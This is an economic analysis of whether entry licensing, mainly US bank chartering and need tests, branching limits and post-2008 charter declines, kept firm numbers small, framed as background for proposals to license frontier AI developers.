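# Whether licensing kept the number of firms small in nuclear power, banking and pharmaceuticals, and what that suggests for frontier AI

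## What an entry licence controls and how its effect on the number of firms is measured

An entry licence is official permission that a firm needs before it may operate, build or sell. Most governments require one to open a bank, market a new drug or run a nuclear reactor, usually for safety, because a failed bank can lose its depositors' savings and a bad drug or a badly run reactor can kill people. Economists have long suspected that licences can also keep out competent firms, either because the authority turns them away or because they cannot afford to apply, leaving the incumbents (the firms already licensed and operating) with fewer rivals. Proposals to license frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, have raised the same worry. Banking, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power have decades of experience with licences, so they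 are a natural place to check whether the worry is justified.

A count of firms alone reveals little about the effect of licensing. According to *On the Historical Rise and (Recent) Decline in the Number of Banks*, a commentary from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the number of banks in the United States nearly tripled from 10,382 in 1900 to 30,812 in 1921. Between 1984 and 2020, the number of commercial banks fell by about 70%. The bank charter, the licence to operate as a bank, existed in both periods. To measure its effect, we need to know how many banks there would have been without it. This number, called the counterfactual, has to be estimated because no register records it.

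### What each licence permits

A bank charter, granted by a state or the federal government, licenses a firm to take deposits and make loans without seeking approval for each one. In practice, a new bank usually must also be approved for deposit insurance by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*, a newsletter of the law firm DLA Piper, note that applicants can generally file both applications at the same time.

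Drug approval works differently, because it licenses a product. The Food and Drug Administration approves a particular drug for particular uses, and a company that already sells twenty drugs has to apply again for the next. A small company can also discover compounds and sell the rights to larger companies without ever holding an approval. The number of approvals is therefore a poor measure of the number of drug companies.

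The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can approve a reactor design, approve a site, and license an operator to build and run a plant. A reactor maker designs and supplies the nuclear part of the plant, and the operator, often an electricity company, holds the licence to run it. The maker can spread the cost of getting a design approved over every plant that uses it, while the operator pays licensing costs for each plant.

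The test an applicant must pass matters as much as the activity being licensed. Under a need test, the authority can refuse a competent applicant because the market already has enough firms, so officials choose the number of firms, or at least its upper limit. Under a fitness test, any applicant that meets a safety or competence standard gets the licence, so the number depends on how many firms find it worthwhile to meet the standard. A very expensive standard could leave only one. A fitness test can also have the effect of a need test. If applicants must prove they will be profitable, for example, the authority can refuse a competent firm because it would face too many rivals to make a profit.

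### Counting entries and exits

Any change in the firm count, the number of independent companies active in an industry, obeys a simple accounting identity:

firms next year = firms now + entrants − failures − mergers

Failures here include voluntary closures, and each merger reduces the number of firms by one. The Mercatus Center treats the number of banks the same way, as the result of entries and exits.

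William Emmons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, counted 14,496 commercial banks in 1984 and 4,377 at the end of 2020, according to Banking Exchange's *US Banks Continue to Decline in Number*. By the identity, exits exceeded entrants by 10,119 over those years. That total could have come from many failures, many mergers, few new banks or any mixture of them. Three single years from the FDIC's series on commercial banks illustrate how much the mixture varies. The column for failures and other exits is calculated as the remainder that makes each row add up.

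| Year | Banks at start | New banks | Mergers | Failures and other exits | Banks at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7,397 | 165 | 282 | 1 | 7,279 |
| 2009 | 7,076 | 25 | 152 | 120 | 6,829 |
| 2016 | 5,338 | 0 | 221 | 5 | 5,112 |

Similar losses in the number of banks can have different causes. The industry lost 247 banks in 2009 and 226 in 2016, but failures and other closures made up almost half of the 2009 loss and hardly any of the 2016 loss.

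A chartering rule acts directly on only one of these columns, the new banks, so the number of entrants is a better place to look for its effect than the total. The St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics* (2026) lists 892 new banks for the six years 2002–2007 and 46 for 2020–2025. Mergers also need separate treatment because when one bank buys another, the number of firms falls, but the loans and deposits typically move to the buyer's books.

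The count also depends on what is treated as a firm. The FDIC's *Structural Change Among Community and Noncommunity Banks* (2012) reports that the number of federally insured bank and thrift charters (thrifts are savings institutions) fell from 17,901 in 1984 to 7,357 in 2011. Part of the fall occurred because holding companies, parent companies that own several banks, merged their banks' charters. A parent that merges five banks into one reduces the charter count by four but does not change the number of independent companies.

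### How many firms a market can support

The identity is true by definition and does not explain why firms enter. To explain entry, economists start from a standard model of free entry, in which any firm willing to pay the entry cost may join the market. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) presents the version with general demand, and *Oligopoly* (Sun, 2016), a set of lecture notes from Wuhan University, gives the solution for b = 1.

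Suppose that buyers will pay a price P = a − bQ when the industry's total output is Q. Here a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is how fast the price drops as output grows. Every firm has the same cost c for each unit it makes. It also pays a fixed cost of entry F, which it must spend before its first sale, whatever it later sells. Firms choose their output independently of one another. With N firms in the market, each one produces (a − c)/(b(N + 1)) and earns a margin of (a − c)/(N + 1) on every unit. Multiplying the two gives its profit before the fixed cost:

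(a − c)² / (b(N + 1)²)

As long as this is more than F, another firm gains by entering, and its arrival lowers the profit of all the others. Entry stops when the profit just covers F. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives

N = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

If (a − c)/√b = 10, the market supports 9 firms when F = 1, 4 firms when F = 4, and 1 firm when F = 25. N + 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of F, so quadrupling F from 1 to 4 only halves N + 1, from 10 to 5.

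The formula seldom gives a whole number. In one of Sun's examples, with a = 10, b = 1, c = 2 and F = 3, it gives about 3.6 firms. With three firms, each makes a profit of 1 after paying the fixed cost. If a fourth entered, each would lose 0.44, so the market settles at three.

The same formula shows why the number of firms alone cannot reveal whether a licence or weaker demand reduced it. With F = 1 and (a − c)/√b = 10, there are 9 firms. A licence that raises F to 4 reduces the number to 4. If F stays at 1 but demand shrinks until (a − c)/√b is 5, the number also falls to 4.

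The effect of a licence also depends on how much of F it accounts for. Part of the fixed cost is technical, since firms would have to design reactors, and do some testing of drugs on patients, whatever the law said. If the technical cost is 1 and the licence adds 3, abolishing the licence raises the number of firms from 4 to 9. If the technical cost is 24 and the licence adds 1, abolishing it still leaves room for only one firm, since the formula gives 1.04 at F = 24. Even an expensive licence may therefore have almost no effect on the number of firms if the technical cost is already very high.

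The model leaves out a good deal, some of it important. It assumes one way for firms to behave towards each other after entry, and the number of firms is sensitive to that assumption. Mankiw and Whinston work through a case where the entrants form a cartel and share the monopoly profit. In the example above, this gives 25 firms at F = 1 instead of 9, because high prices attract more entrants. If any two firms would instead undercut each other until price equals unit cost, a second firm could not recover F, so only one firm enters at any F up to 25.

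All firms in the model are identical and enter at the same moment. Real incumbents have already spent their fixed cost and do not get it back by leaving, so a new and costlier licence stops entrants at once but removes existing firms slowly, if at all. The model also leaves out mergers. Its licence affects only F, whereas a real one may also raise the running cost c, or raise demand because customers trust a licensed product more. If a licence lifts F from 1 to 1.44 and, by reassuring buyers, lifts (a − c)/√b from 10 to 12, the market still has 9 firms.

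Even if licences kept the number of firms small, that did not necessarily do harm. Mankiw and Whinston show that when firms sell the same product, free entry tends to bring in too many of them, because each newcomer takes some of its sales from other firms but still adds its own fixed cost. In their examples, seven firms enter when three would be best for buyers and sellers together, and twenty-six enter when eight would be best. They mention a licensing fee as a way to improve the outcome. When products differ and buyers value variety, free entry can instead bring in too few firms.

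### How a licence can act, and what else could be responsible

The most direct way for a licence to limit the number of firms is rationing, in which the authority grants fewer licences than there are competent applicants. A need test allows this. In the example with F = 1, suppose officials stop at 3 licences. Each of the three firms earns 5.25 after its fixed cost, and six more firms would like to enter. The signs of rationing are therefore refused applications and lasting profits above the cost of entry.

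A licence can also raise the fixed cost of entry, through tests, paperwork, minimum capital or specialist staff. There may then be no queue of applicants and no unusual profit, because the firms that stay out have calculated that entry isn't worth the cost and don't apply. Evidence for this effect therefore has to come from the cost itself.

Delay and uncertainty work like a higher fixed cost. If an applicant has a one-in-four chance of getting the licence and loses F when it fails, the profit from entering has to be at least 4F to make applying worthwhile. In the example, that reduces the number of firms from 9 to 4, even though each application costs the same as before. Waiting has a similar effect because the money spent earns nothing in the meantime. Some authorities publish targets for how long a decision should take. Hare and colleagues report that in August 2026 the FDIC set a target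 of giving a contingent answer on deposit insurance within 120 days of a satisfactory application, with final approval within another twelve months.

Finally, incumbents may influence the authority. They can press for a need test, a standard that they already meet and newcomers do not, or a slower procedure, so their influence usually affects the number of firms through the other three channels. In the extreme case, which economists call regulatory capture, the regulator decides in the interest of the firms it regulates and against the public interest.

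Factors unrelated to licensing can produce the same low count. Demand may fall. Economies of scale, which let large firms produce more cheaply than small ones, may grow, perhaps because the technical part of F has risen. Or firms may merge, for instance because the law now allows mergers it used to forbid. Licensing can also interact with these factors. High licensing costs can make a merger more attractive, and a newcomer may prefer to buy a licensed firm rather than apply for its own licence, which changes the firm's owner but not the number of firms.

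### Finding a counterfactual

Nobody can observe the same industry with and without its licence, so researchers look for a substitute, such as another country with a different rule. The comparison is less reliable the more the countries differ in other ways, including their history. American banking is often compared with Canadian banking, but the Mercatus Center points out that Canada had a wave of bank mergers in the second half of the nineteenth century. A difference in the number of banks today therefore need not come from how the two countries now grant charters.

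A second substitute is to compare the years before and after a change in the rules. This can mislead if something else changed at the same time. The FDIC's series shows 178 new American banks in 2006 and none in 2012. Regulation tightened between those years, but the 2008 financial crisis also happened then, so regulation may not explain the whole drop. Sanneh (2026), in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back*, an article in the trade paper American Banker, also reports research suggesting that the decline began before regulation became tougher. A before-and-after comparison is much stronger when the rule changes in some places and not in others, because the places without the change give an idea of what would have happened anyway.

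The third substitute is a statistical model. A researcher estimates how entry responded to demand, interest rates and other factors in the years before a rule, uses those estimates to predict entry in the years after it, and attributes the difference between predicted and actual entry to the rule. This can be done for a single country with a single rule change, which is often all there is to study. Its weakness is that the effects of any factors the researcher left out are also attributed to the rule.

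### Firm counts in the three industries

Counts of banks vary by source and by which institutions they include. For 1921, the Mercatus Center gives 30,812 banks, Emmons gives 30,456, and FRED's *Number of Commercial Banks in the United States*, a Federal Reserve series, gives 29,788. The FDIC lists 3,815 commercial banks and 521 savings institutions at the end of 2025. Headline figures usually combine the two, as does the count of 4,238 institutions in an August 2026 press release (FDIC, 2026), so they aren't comparable with the 1984 figure of 14,496, which covers only commercial banks.

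Reactor makers are harder to count. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, listed nineteen names as suppliers of the world's reactors at the end of 2012, four of them American: Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox. The list uses the names under which the reactors were supplied, so it can include firms that are no longer independent. Westinghouse and Toshiba appear separately, for example, although Toshiba then owned most of Westinghouse.

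The number of drug companies depends almost entirely on the definition. A firm that sells only copies of old medicines counts under some definitions, but not under one that requires approval for a new chemical entity, a drug whose active ingredient has never been approved before. A laboratory with one compound in trials is also hard to classify, because it is developing a drug but sells none. The dashes in the table mark counts left to the sections on each industry, which first define what counts as a firm.

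| Industry | Unit counted | Early | Middle | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | US commercial banks (charters) | 29,788 (1921) | 14,496 (1984) | 3,815 (end of 2025) |
| Nuclear power | American reactor makers, by name of original supplier | – | 4 (end of 2012) | – |
| Pharmaceuticals | Companies with an approved new chemical entity | – | – | – |

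## Bank charters granted or refused according to local need

The United States let people open banks fairly freely until 1935, when it introduced a test of local need, so researchers can compare how many new banks opened under each rule.

### Free banking and the peak of 1921

In the early nineteenth century, a group that wanted to open a bank usually needed its state legislature to pass an act for that one bank. Around the middle of the century, some states, including Illinois, Texas and Wisconsin, prohibited banks, while Indiana and Missouri allowed only state-controlled monopolies (Sylla, 1969).

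Starting in New York and Michigan in the late 1830s, free banking laws replaced the special act with an application to a state official. Rockoff (1975) explains that "free" referred only to entry, and a free bank could still face limits on what it did with its money. By 1863, when a federal law opened the whole country to banking, only Texas and Oregon still prohibited it.

Opening a bank remained expensive under free entry. Bodenhorn (2004) found that after New York's 1838 law, new banks opened there at a faster rate than before and than in other states, but bank capital per person did not grow significantly more. Many of the new banks were small. They had to put up bonds as collateral, a barrier Bodenhorn considers comparable to the cost of getting a charter from the legislature.

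From 1863, founders could also apply for a federal charter from the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who licenses national banks. Hugh McCulloch, the first Comptroller, took some account of local need. He asked applicants about their town's population, business and growth prospects, and looked into its existing banking facilities. But applicants unhappy with one authority, state or federal, could try the other. An authority that refused too many would have had few banks to supervise, so competition between the two systems helped to keep entry open.

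Federal law did set a minimum amount of capital, and a new national bank in a town with more than 6,000 inhabitants needed twice as much equity, the money put in by its owners, as one in a smaller town. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2018), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, used this threshold to compare places with high and low barriers to entry. Where entry was easier, banks lent more but also failed more often. The towns shared a national economy and a federal regulator, so neither can explain the difference.

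Opening a bank was easiest in the first two decades of the twentieth century. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Studies in Banking Competition and the Banking Structure* (1966), the number of commercial banks grew from about 13,000 in 1900 to 29,086 in June 1920. Almost all the new offices were new banks rather than branches. They were concentrated heavily in the farm states of the Midwest and Great Plains, and they faced no significant legal barriers. The number peaked at about 30,000 in 1921.

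### The collapse of 1921–33 and the need test

The number of banks then halved in twelve years. *The banking situation in the United States, 1921—33* (1996), a chapter in a book on the banking panics of the Great Depression, counts 15,348 banks that suspended business or merged, including 5,712 suspensions in 1921–29 and 9,096 in 1930–33. The total may be too low, because it leaves only 540 mergers, while the Comptroller's office counts about 2,300 in 1930–33 alone. However, some suspended banks later reopened.

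Panics explain only part of the collapse. The failures of the 1920s happened without a general loss of confidence among depositors, and even in 1930–32, over 60% of closures came in months without a panic. The Comptroller's office partly blames the earlier boom in charters. By 1920, the country had more banking offices per person than ever before, many of them in small farming towns. Farming then did badly in the 1920s, and cars let people use banks further from home. Limits on branching had also added to the number of small, separate banks.

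If having too many banks had caused the failures, limiting entry could be seen as a safety measure. *Entry into U.S. Banking Markets*, a study of the charter process, quotes the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued from the restriction's date, 1935, that it was meant to prevent another collapse like that of the early 1930s.

The Banking Act of 1935 set up a federal need test for banks with deposit insurance. States could still charter banks, but a new state bank that wanted insurance needed approval from the FDIC or membership in the Federal Reserve System. The Comptroller still chartered national banks. Founders therefore had less chance of finding a more lenient regulator, although three federal agencies shared the power to refuse them.

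### How many banks did the need test prevent?

Peltzman (1965), in *Entry in commercial banking*, tried to estimate how many banks would have opened without the restriction. He treated the years from 1921 to the 1935 Act as a period of free entry and compared them with 1936–62. His statistical model included profitability, because lower profits could also have reduced entry in the later period. He concluded that the restriction had reduced the rate of entry by at least 50%.

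The main weakness is his treatment of profits. If a need test keeps competitors out, it also raises existing banks' profits. A model that takes those profits as given will predict too many entrants, because competition from the entrants would have brought profits down. In the earlier example with three licences, anyone who assumed that newcomers would keep earning the licensed firms' 5.25 would predict many more than the six entrants the market has room for.

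Peltzman therefore probably overestimated the effect. Linda and Franklin Edwards reached the same conclusion when they re-analysed his data in 1974, but they agreed that the restriction had substantially reduced entry. Their own estimate is also questionable, because profits and entry affect each other and they should have estimated the two together.

Ignoring profits gives a similar result. The number of banks opening each year averaged about 1.7% of existing banks in 1921–35 and 0.7% in 1936–62. These figures count reopened banks as new and leave out 1933 and 1934, when a very large number reopened. With about 14,000 banks in the country, a fall of one percentage point means 140 fewer openings a year.

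But entry would probably have fallen somewhat even without the need test. The later period includes the end of the Depression and the Second World War, when few people would have started a bank under any rule. Bank failures, which in the 1920s could leave a town with customers for a new bank to serve, also became rare once the FDIC existed. Only 62 banks failed in the whole country between 1952 and the middle of 1965.

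### James Saxon's charters

A policy change in the early 1960s provides a better check. James Saxon became Comptroller of the Currency in November 1961 and began to grant federal charters much more readily than his predecessors. He had no power over state charters, so they give a rough idea of what would have happened without him. The numbers of banks come from his office, and the last column is calculated from them.

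| Year | New national banks | New state banks | National banks as a share of all new banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–60, yearly average | 18.6 | 72.8 | 20% |
| 1958 | 18 | 78 | 19% |
| 1959 | 24 | 94 | 20% |
| 1960 | 34 | 103 | 25% |
| 1961 | 26 | 86 | 23% |
| 1962 | 65 | 120 | 35% |
| 1963 | 164 | 136 | 55% |
| 1964 | 205 | 136 | 60% |

Between 1961 and 1964, the number of new national banks rose almost eightfold, while the number of new state banks rose by 58%. Economic growth could explain part of both increases, since real national output was 17% higher in 1964 than in 1960, but growth alone probably doesn't explain why the increase was so much larger for national banks.

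We can roughly estimate Saxon's effect by comparing national banks with state banks. State bank openings rose by 48%, from an average of 92 a year in 1958–60 to 136 in 1963–64. If national bank openings had grown at the same rate, they would have risen from 25 a year to about 38. They actually rose to 185. By this estimate, the new policy added about 147 banks a year that the old policy would have kept out. These made up 46% of all the banks that opened in 1963–64, close to Peltzman's estimate of one-half.

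There are reasons to be cautious about the match. Some founders who got a federal charter from Saxon would otherwise have got one from their state, which makes his effect look larger than it was. State authorities may also have granted charters more freely to avoid losing applicants to him, which would make his effect look smaller than it was.

The larger problem is that the estimate includes a backlog, which could be cleared only once. According to the Comptroller's office, earlier policy had left a shortage of banks as people and businesses moved after the war. When Saxon relaxed the policy, many of the founders he let in would have opened a bank years earlier if they had been allowed to. Federal chartering slowed in the second half of 1964, and by 1966, his last year in office, the overall rate of entry had fallen back to its level before he arrived. The 46% estimate is therefore probably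 too high for the long-run effect of his policy.

Saxon kept the need test, however. His office still considered public demand, likely profits and the effect on competitors, and it temporarily stopped chartering in some markets. The comparison measures the difference between a strict need test and a looser one, so it could miss part of the effect of having a test at all.

The evidence fits rationing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency wrote that "bank charters are valuable because they are limited in supply" and described strong pressure from both applicants and their opponents. Under Saxon, the office had an interest in portraying earlier policy as too strict, but the jump in charters supports its account. If the expense of opening a bank had kept people out, a more generous Comptroller would have made little difference.

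### The effect on the total number of banks

Halving entry has a much smaller effect on the total number of banks, at least for the first decade or two. The country had 14,044 commercial banks at the end of 1946 and 13,473 at the end of 1960, and 1,279 new ones opened in between. If Peltzman was right, the need test kept out another 1,279. Had they all survived, there would have been 14,752 banks in 1960, so the test would have reduced the total by about 9%.

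That is still enough that the number of banks would have grown instead of shrinking. But 9% is probably an overestimate for the period, because some of the extra banks would have failed or merged, and their competition would have discouraged others from opening. The 9% also doesn't include the effect of restrictions before 1947, which would add to it.

During Saxon's surge in 1961–64, 938 new banks opened, the highest rate of entry since the war. The total number of banks still rose by only 287, or 2%, because about 650 others disappeared, mainly through mergers.

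### Easier entry from the 1960s to 2008

Entry picked up again from 1968. Relative to the number of existing banks, it was about as high on average in 1962–83 as in 1921–35. This may mean that the need test had stopped keeping many banks out, but the test itself remained. Around 1980, the *Business Law Newsletter*, a publication for Colorado lawyers, still listed the need for a new bank among the three main criteria for both state and federal charters, alongside capital and competent management. It also reported that the Comptroller's office was markedly liberalising its policy. The same legal test can therefore be strict or lenient, depending on the officials who apply it.

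The large number of new banks does not prove that anyone competent could get a charter. For much of this period, the law capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, which gave them cheap money to lend and could have made opening a bank more attractive. If more people wanted to open banks than in the 1920s, a similar number could have opened even with some restriction still in place. The authorities may also have begun granting charters more freely well before Saxon, as entry was already edging up in the 1950s.

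New banks continued to open in large numbers for another two decades. *Where Are All the New Banks* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) reports that more than 130 opened in an average year between 1976 and 2009, and nearly 300 in some years. Only four opened from 2010 through 2015. The count includes savings institutions but excludes new subsidiaries of existing banks.

### Why new banks stopped opening after 2008

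Approvals fell just as clearly. *How to Improve the Bank Charter Application Process* (2025), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports an average of 144 approved charter applications a year from 2000 to 2007, but only 71 in total from 2010 to 2023, with none in four of those years.

Regulation was an obvious possible cause. In 2009, the FDIC began requiring new banks to follow their approved business plans for seven years instead of three. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, then added many new rules for banks in general. But the economy was also weak, and interest rates had fallen almost to zero.

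Low interest rates are particularly hard on new banks. An established bank still earns money from loans it made when rates were higher, but a new one has no such loans. New banks also keep about 22% of their assets, on average, in overnight loans to other banks, compared with 4% for small incumbents. These loans earn the federal funds rate. Between 1984 and 2013, the correlation between this rate and banks' interest margin (interest earned minus interest paid, as a share of assets) was 0.92 for new banks and 0.65 for small incumbents.

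Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, built a statistical model to separate the effect of regulation from these other causes. It treats the decision to open a bank as a question of expected profit. A bank opens in a county in a given year if

β₁X + β₂i + β₃r + β₄R + ε > 0

X stands for local demand, such as population and income, i for the federal funds rate, and r for the risk that local borrowers won't repay. R stands for regulation, and ε covers everything else. The β's are weights, which Adams and Gramlich estimated from 117,944 observations, each covering one county in one year between 1976 and 2013. A second version starts in 1999, when data on unemployment and borrowers' credit became available. Only 2.7% of the observations include a new bank.

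Regulation is difficult to put into numbers, so the model gives each major law a variable that is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards. The variable for 2010 represents the regime after the crisis. By setting it to 0 or 1, Adams and Gramlich could predict how many banks would have opened with or without that regime, in a good or bad economy.

| Economy | 2010 switch | New banks a year (data from 1999) | New banks a year (data from 1976) |
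|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2006 | Off | 136 | 143 |
| As in 2013 | Off | 34 | 35 |
| As in 2006 | On | 9 | 7 |

The actual number in 2006 was 145, so the model fits that year well. Moving from the economy of 2006 to that of 2013 reduces the number of new banks in the model by about 75% even with the switch off, so the paper concludes that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation.

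A weak economy alone would have left about 25% of the new banks, a fall of 75%. The 2010 switch alone, with the economy of 2006, would have left about 6%, a fall of 94%. The two falls add up to more than 100% because the same founder can have both reasons not to open a bank, so the 25% not explained by the economy doesn't measure the effect of regulation. Together, the weak economy and the switch would leave roughly 1.6% of 136, or two banks a year.

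The 2010 switch covers regulation and any other lasting change that began at about the same time, such as investors becoming more afraid of risk. Adams and Gramlich therefore conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none to 93% of the decline. Removing the new rules in 2013 would have brought in at most about 34 banks a year, and possibly none.

### How reliable is the 75%?

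The estimate depends heavily on how the model treats very low interest rates. The main version uses the logarithm of the federal funds rate, so halving the rate has the same effect in the model whether it falls from 10% to 5% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. The rate fell from about 5% in 2006 to about 0.1% in 2013. In logarithms, that fall is more than three times as large as the fall from 16.4%, the highest rate in the data, to 5%. Before the crisis, the rate had never gone below 1.1%, so the earlier data contain no evidence of how founders react to rates near zero.

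When Adams and Gramlich used the rate itself instead of its logarithm, the share of the decline explained by the economy dropped to 52% with the data from 1999 and 31% with the data from 1976. They regard these figures as lower bounds. Most of their other versions gave between 61% and 86%. "At least 75%" therefore fits their preferred versions but overstates the results as a whole.

The estimates also depend on the date chosen for the switch. Founders who expected the new rules might have stayed away before they took effect. If the switch starts in 2008 instead of 2010, the economy explains 86% of the decline in the version with data from 1999, and the switch alone would have reduced entry by only 48%. The federal rules changed everywhere at once, so no unaffected part of the country can serve as a comparison.

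Two further observations by Adams and Gramlich support a large role for the economy. Existing banks, to which the FDIC's seven-year rule did not apply, also opened far fewer branches in places new to them. Running costs other than interest, which should include the cost of complying with regulation, did not clearly rise as a share of assets. Neither observation rules out a role for regulation. Stricter rules on capital or mortgages could discourage both new banks and expansion by old ones, and the costs of banks that opened are weak evidence about founders who were put off.

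### The case against the application process

The CLS Blue Sky Blog agrees that low interest rates hurt the profits of small banks, but it also blames high entry costs and an application process that became longer and more rigorous. These would act like a higher fixed cost rather than rationing charters as the old need test did. We can't tell from the number of approvals which of the two happened.

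The official fee is too small to matter. The median fee for a state charter was $3,000, according to figures that state bank supervisors collected in 2010 and Adams and Gramlich reproduce. On average, a new bank raised about $7.5 million in capital in the median state and about $30 million in New York, though the legal minimum was usually far lower.

Capital is not a fixed cost of entry in the sense used earlier, though, because the founders don't spend it. It still belongs to the bank's owners, and the bank can lend it. The founders do risk losing it, and they give up income while they wait for approval. A longer wait means more lost income, and having to keep to a business plan for seven years makes it harder to change course if the plan turns out badly. Lawyers, consultants and staff hired before opening do add to the fixed cost. Adams and Gramlich did not measure these expenses, so the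 fixed cost of entry before and after 2009 remains uncertain.

The new rules may have had only a modest effect on the total number of banks up to 2023, even if they deterred every founder whom the economy did not. At the earlier rate of 144 a year, about 2,000 banks would have opened in 2010–2023, instead of 71. The model implies that without the new rules, only about a quarter of the 2,000 would have opened if the economy had stayed as it was in 2013. That is around 430 more than opened, or 10% of the 4,238 insured institutions the FDIC counted in August 2026. The figure would be higher if the improving economy had made more people want to start banks.

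### New banks since interest rates rose

Interest rates have since recovered, which allows a test that Adams and Gramlich could not run. The federal funds rate was above 5% for much of 2023 and 2024, roughly its level in 2006. New banks did not return in large numbers, as they should have if low rates and a weak economy fully explained their absence. The St. Louis Fed counted 46 new banks in 2020–2025, an average of fewer than eight a year. The model predicted seven to nine a year for an economy like that of 2006 with the 2010 switch still on.

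The comparison is rough, since interest rates were close to zero again in 2020 and 2021 and it takes time to open a bank. But two years at the 2006 pace would alone have produced 290 new banks, so something other than low interest rates has evidently kept founders away.

A stricter application process is one possible explanation, and I think it is more plausible now than it was in 2014. Another is that small banks now find it harder to compete with large ones, for instance because of the cost of technology. A third is that founders prefer to get a charter by buying an existing bank.

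Approval policy may be changing again. Sanneh reported in 2026 that applications were up, and the FDIC now aims to give a first answer within 120 days. It is too early to call this a recovery, because more applications may not lead to more openings. If many more banks open while interest rates and demand change little, that would be the best evidence so far that the application process had been keeping them out.

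## Branching limits and mergers in banking

The United States had between 13,000 and 15,000 banks for about 50 years after 1933, according to USAFacts' *What's behind the decline in US banks?*. For most of that time, founders had to pass a test of local need, so officials could turn away competent applicants. We would expect that to keep the number of banks small, but it stayed high because state and federal law also limited where a bank could do business.

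### One bank for each town

Most states restricted branching, which means running more than one office. Some let a bank open branches only in its own city or county, and states with "unit banking" laws allowed no branches at all. Until the early 1990s, Illinois protected the area immediately around each bank's main office, where its regulator could forbid rivals to open branches. States also barred out-of-state banks.

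*Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry* (Kroszner and Strahan, 2014) traces limits on bank branching to state budgets. The Constitution stopped the states from issuing paper money or taxing trade between them, so in the early nineteenth century they raised money from banks instead, by charging for charters, taxing banks and owning bank shares. Banks provided more than 10% of state revenue in a dozen states, and more than half in Massachusetts and Delaware. A bank chartered elsewhere paid the state no fee, so the state had a reason to exclude it. Limits on branching within the state created local monopolies, and the state could take a share of their profits.

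Even a well-run bank cannot easily win customers in a town where it may not open an office, so each town needs its own bank. The free-entry model from the first section shows how much this can affect the number of banks. Suppose there are 100 identical towns, each with (a − c)/√b = 10, and a bank's fixed cost of 4 consists of 3 for a head office and 1 for premises in the town. Without branching, each town has room for four banks, so the country has 400.

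With branching, a bank pays for its head office once, plus 1 for each town it serves. Eight banks can each profitably run an office in all 100 towns, because each earns 100/81, or about 1.23, per town before fixed costs. If a ninth joined, each would earn only 1 per town, which would cover the premises but leave nothing for the head office. The number of banks in the country falls from 400 to eight, while the number competing in each town rises from four to eight.

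The example assumes that a bank saves a lot by sharing one head office among many towns. If it saved nothing, local banks could survive next to the branches of larger ones, and lifting the limit would change little.

Branching limits also made banks fragile, since a bank with one office depended on one town's economy. Kroszner and Strahan cite research on Arizona, Mississippi and South Carolina, which allowed branching. During the farm crisis of the 1920s, banks with branches in those states failed much less often than banks without them. The limits therefore probably contributed to the collapse of 1921–33. After that, deposit insurance and weak competition kept failures rare until the 1980s. There were also few mergers and new banks, so the number of banks hardly changed.

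### The comparison with Canada

Canada also required a charter to open a bank, but let banks open branches across the country. In the 1930s it had a few large banks, none of which failed that decade. *Has Deregulation Affected Births, Deaths, and Marriages* (Jeon and Miller, 2005) gives 1998 figures for both countries.

| 1998 | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 51 (8 domestic, 43 foreign) | 8,774 |

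The foreign banks held just over 1% of Canadian bank assets, so the eight domestic banks did nearly all the business. The United States had about nine times as many people as Canada, so with the same number of banks per person as Canada, which had 51 banks, it would have had only about 459. By 1998, the number of American banks had already fallen by 39% since 1984.

Other differences could explain part of the gap. Only the national government chartered Canadian banks, whereas American founders could choose between state and federal charters. Mergers also reduced the number of Canadian banks, though they partly depended on nationwide branching, which let a bank keep the offices of the banks it bought. Bank failures narrowed the gap in the 1930s, because thousands of American banks failed and no Canadian ones did.

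Two countries are too few to separate these causes. The American states provide a better comparison because they lifted their limits at different times.

### How the states and Congress lifted the limits

In 1970, only twelve states let banks open branches freely throughout the state. Another 38 relaxed their rules between 1970 and 1994, usually in two steps. They first let a holding company turn the banks it owned, including any it had just bought, into branches of a single bank. Later, they also let banks open new branches anywhere in the state. For a time, therefore, many banks could expand across the state only by buying other banks, and each purchase reduced the number of banks.

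Expansion across state lines took longer. Holding companies had avoided the limits by buying banks in several states, but from 1956 federal law required them to get permission from the target bank's state, and no state gave it. In the 1970s, Maine offered to admit holding companies from any state that would admit Maine's. No state took up the offer until 1982, when Alaska and New York passed similar laws. By 1992, every state except Hawaii had passed such a law. Here too, holding companies entered by buying existing banks.

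The Riegle-Neal Interstate Banking and Branching Efficiency Act of 1994 let banks and holding companies enter another state without that state's permission, and interstate branching became fully legal in 1997. In 1994, ten banks had a total of 328 interstate branches. By 2005, 387 banks had about 28,000 interstate branches, almost 40% of all bank offices in the country.

### More mergers and more new banks

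The number of banks began to fall in the early 1980s, as states were lifting their branching limits, and Kroszner and Strahan attribute most of the fall to mergers. The timing alone doesn't prove that lifting the limits caused the fall. Banks also faced high interest rates and a wave of failures in the 1980s, and cash machines had made it easier to serve customers far from a branch.

Jeon and Miller used differences between states to look for the effect of rules on branching and holding companies. For each state and the District of Columbia in each year from 1978 to 1998, they calculated new charters, failures and mergers as shares of the number of banks. They then related these rates to the rules, allowing for the finances of each state's banks and the state's unemployment rate and population.

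States with freer in-state branching had more mergers, as expected, but also more new charters. They did not have more failures. Jeon and Miller measured the freedom to branch by the number of branches per bank. When this number was one standard deviation higher, the charter rate and the merger rate were each about a third of a standard deviation higher.

One explanation for why the same change would encourage both mergers and new banks is that a merger leaves an opening for a new bank. Small businesses may lose the service they had from the old bank, and managers who lose their jobs can start another. In Jeon and Miller's data, more mergers in a state were followed by more new charters in later years. Two earlier studies found that mergers encouraged new banks, while one found that they discouraged them.

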